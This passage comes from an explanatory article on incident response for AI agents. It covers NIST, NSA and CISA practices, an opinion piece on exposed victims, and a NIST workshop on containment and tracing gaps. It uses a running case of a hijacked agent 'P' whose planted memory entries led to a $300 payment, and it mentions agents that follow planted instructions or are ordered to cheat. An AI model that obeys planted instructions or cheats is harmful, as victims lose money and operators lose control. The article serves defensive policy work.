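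The practices are written for operators. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims exposed. A timeline is of limited use to a company that hasn't recorded which of its memory entries came from P. Victims therefore need their own records and a way to hold payments while they search those records.

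P's hijack also falls outside the document's definition of a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA limit the term to significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. This excludes both an agent that followed planted instructions and one whose owner ordered it to cheat. The same precautions would still help, but operators would have to treat the hijack as an ordinary security incident.

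MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general guidance on such incidents to cover AI, and is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction. At a NIST workshop in May, participants warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also discussed ways to trace actions across several agents, and the workshop identified a need for contracts that specify in more detail who must report an incident. A marketplace could already require notice to every affected buyer within an hour of a revocation. The company would then have heard about P by noon, five hours before the $300 left its account.
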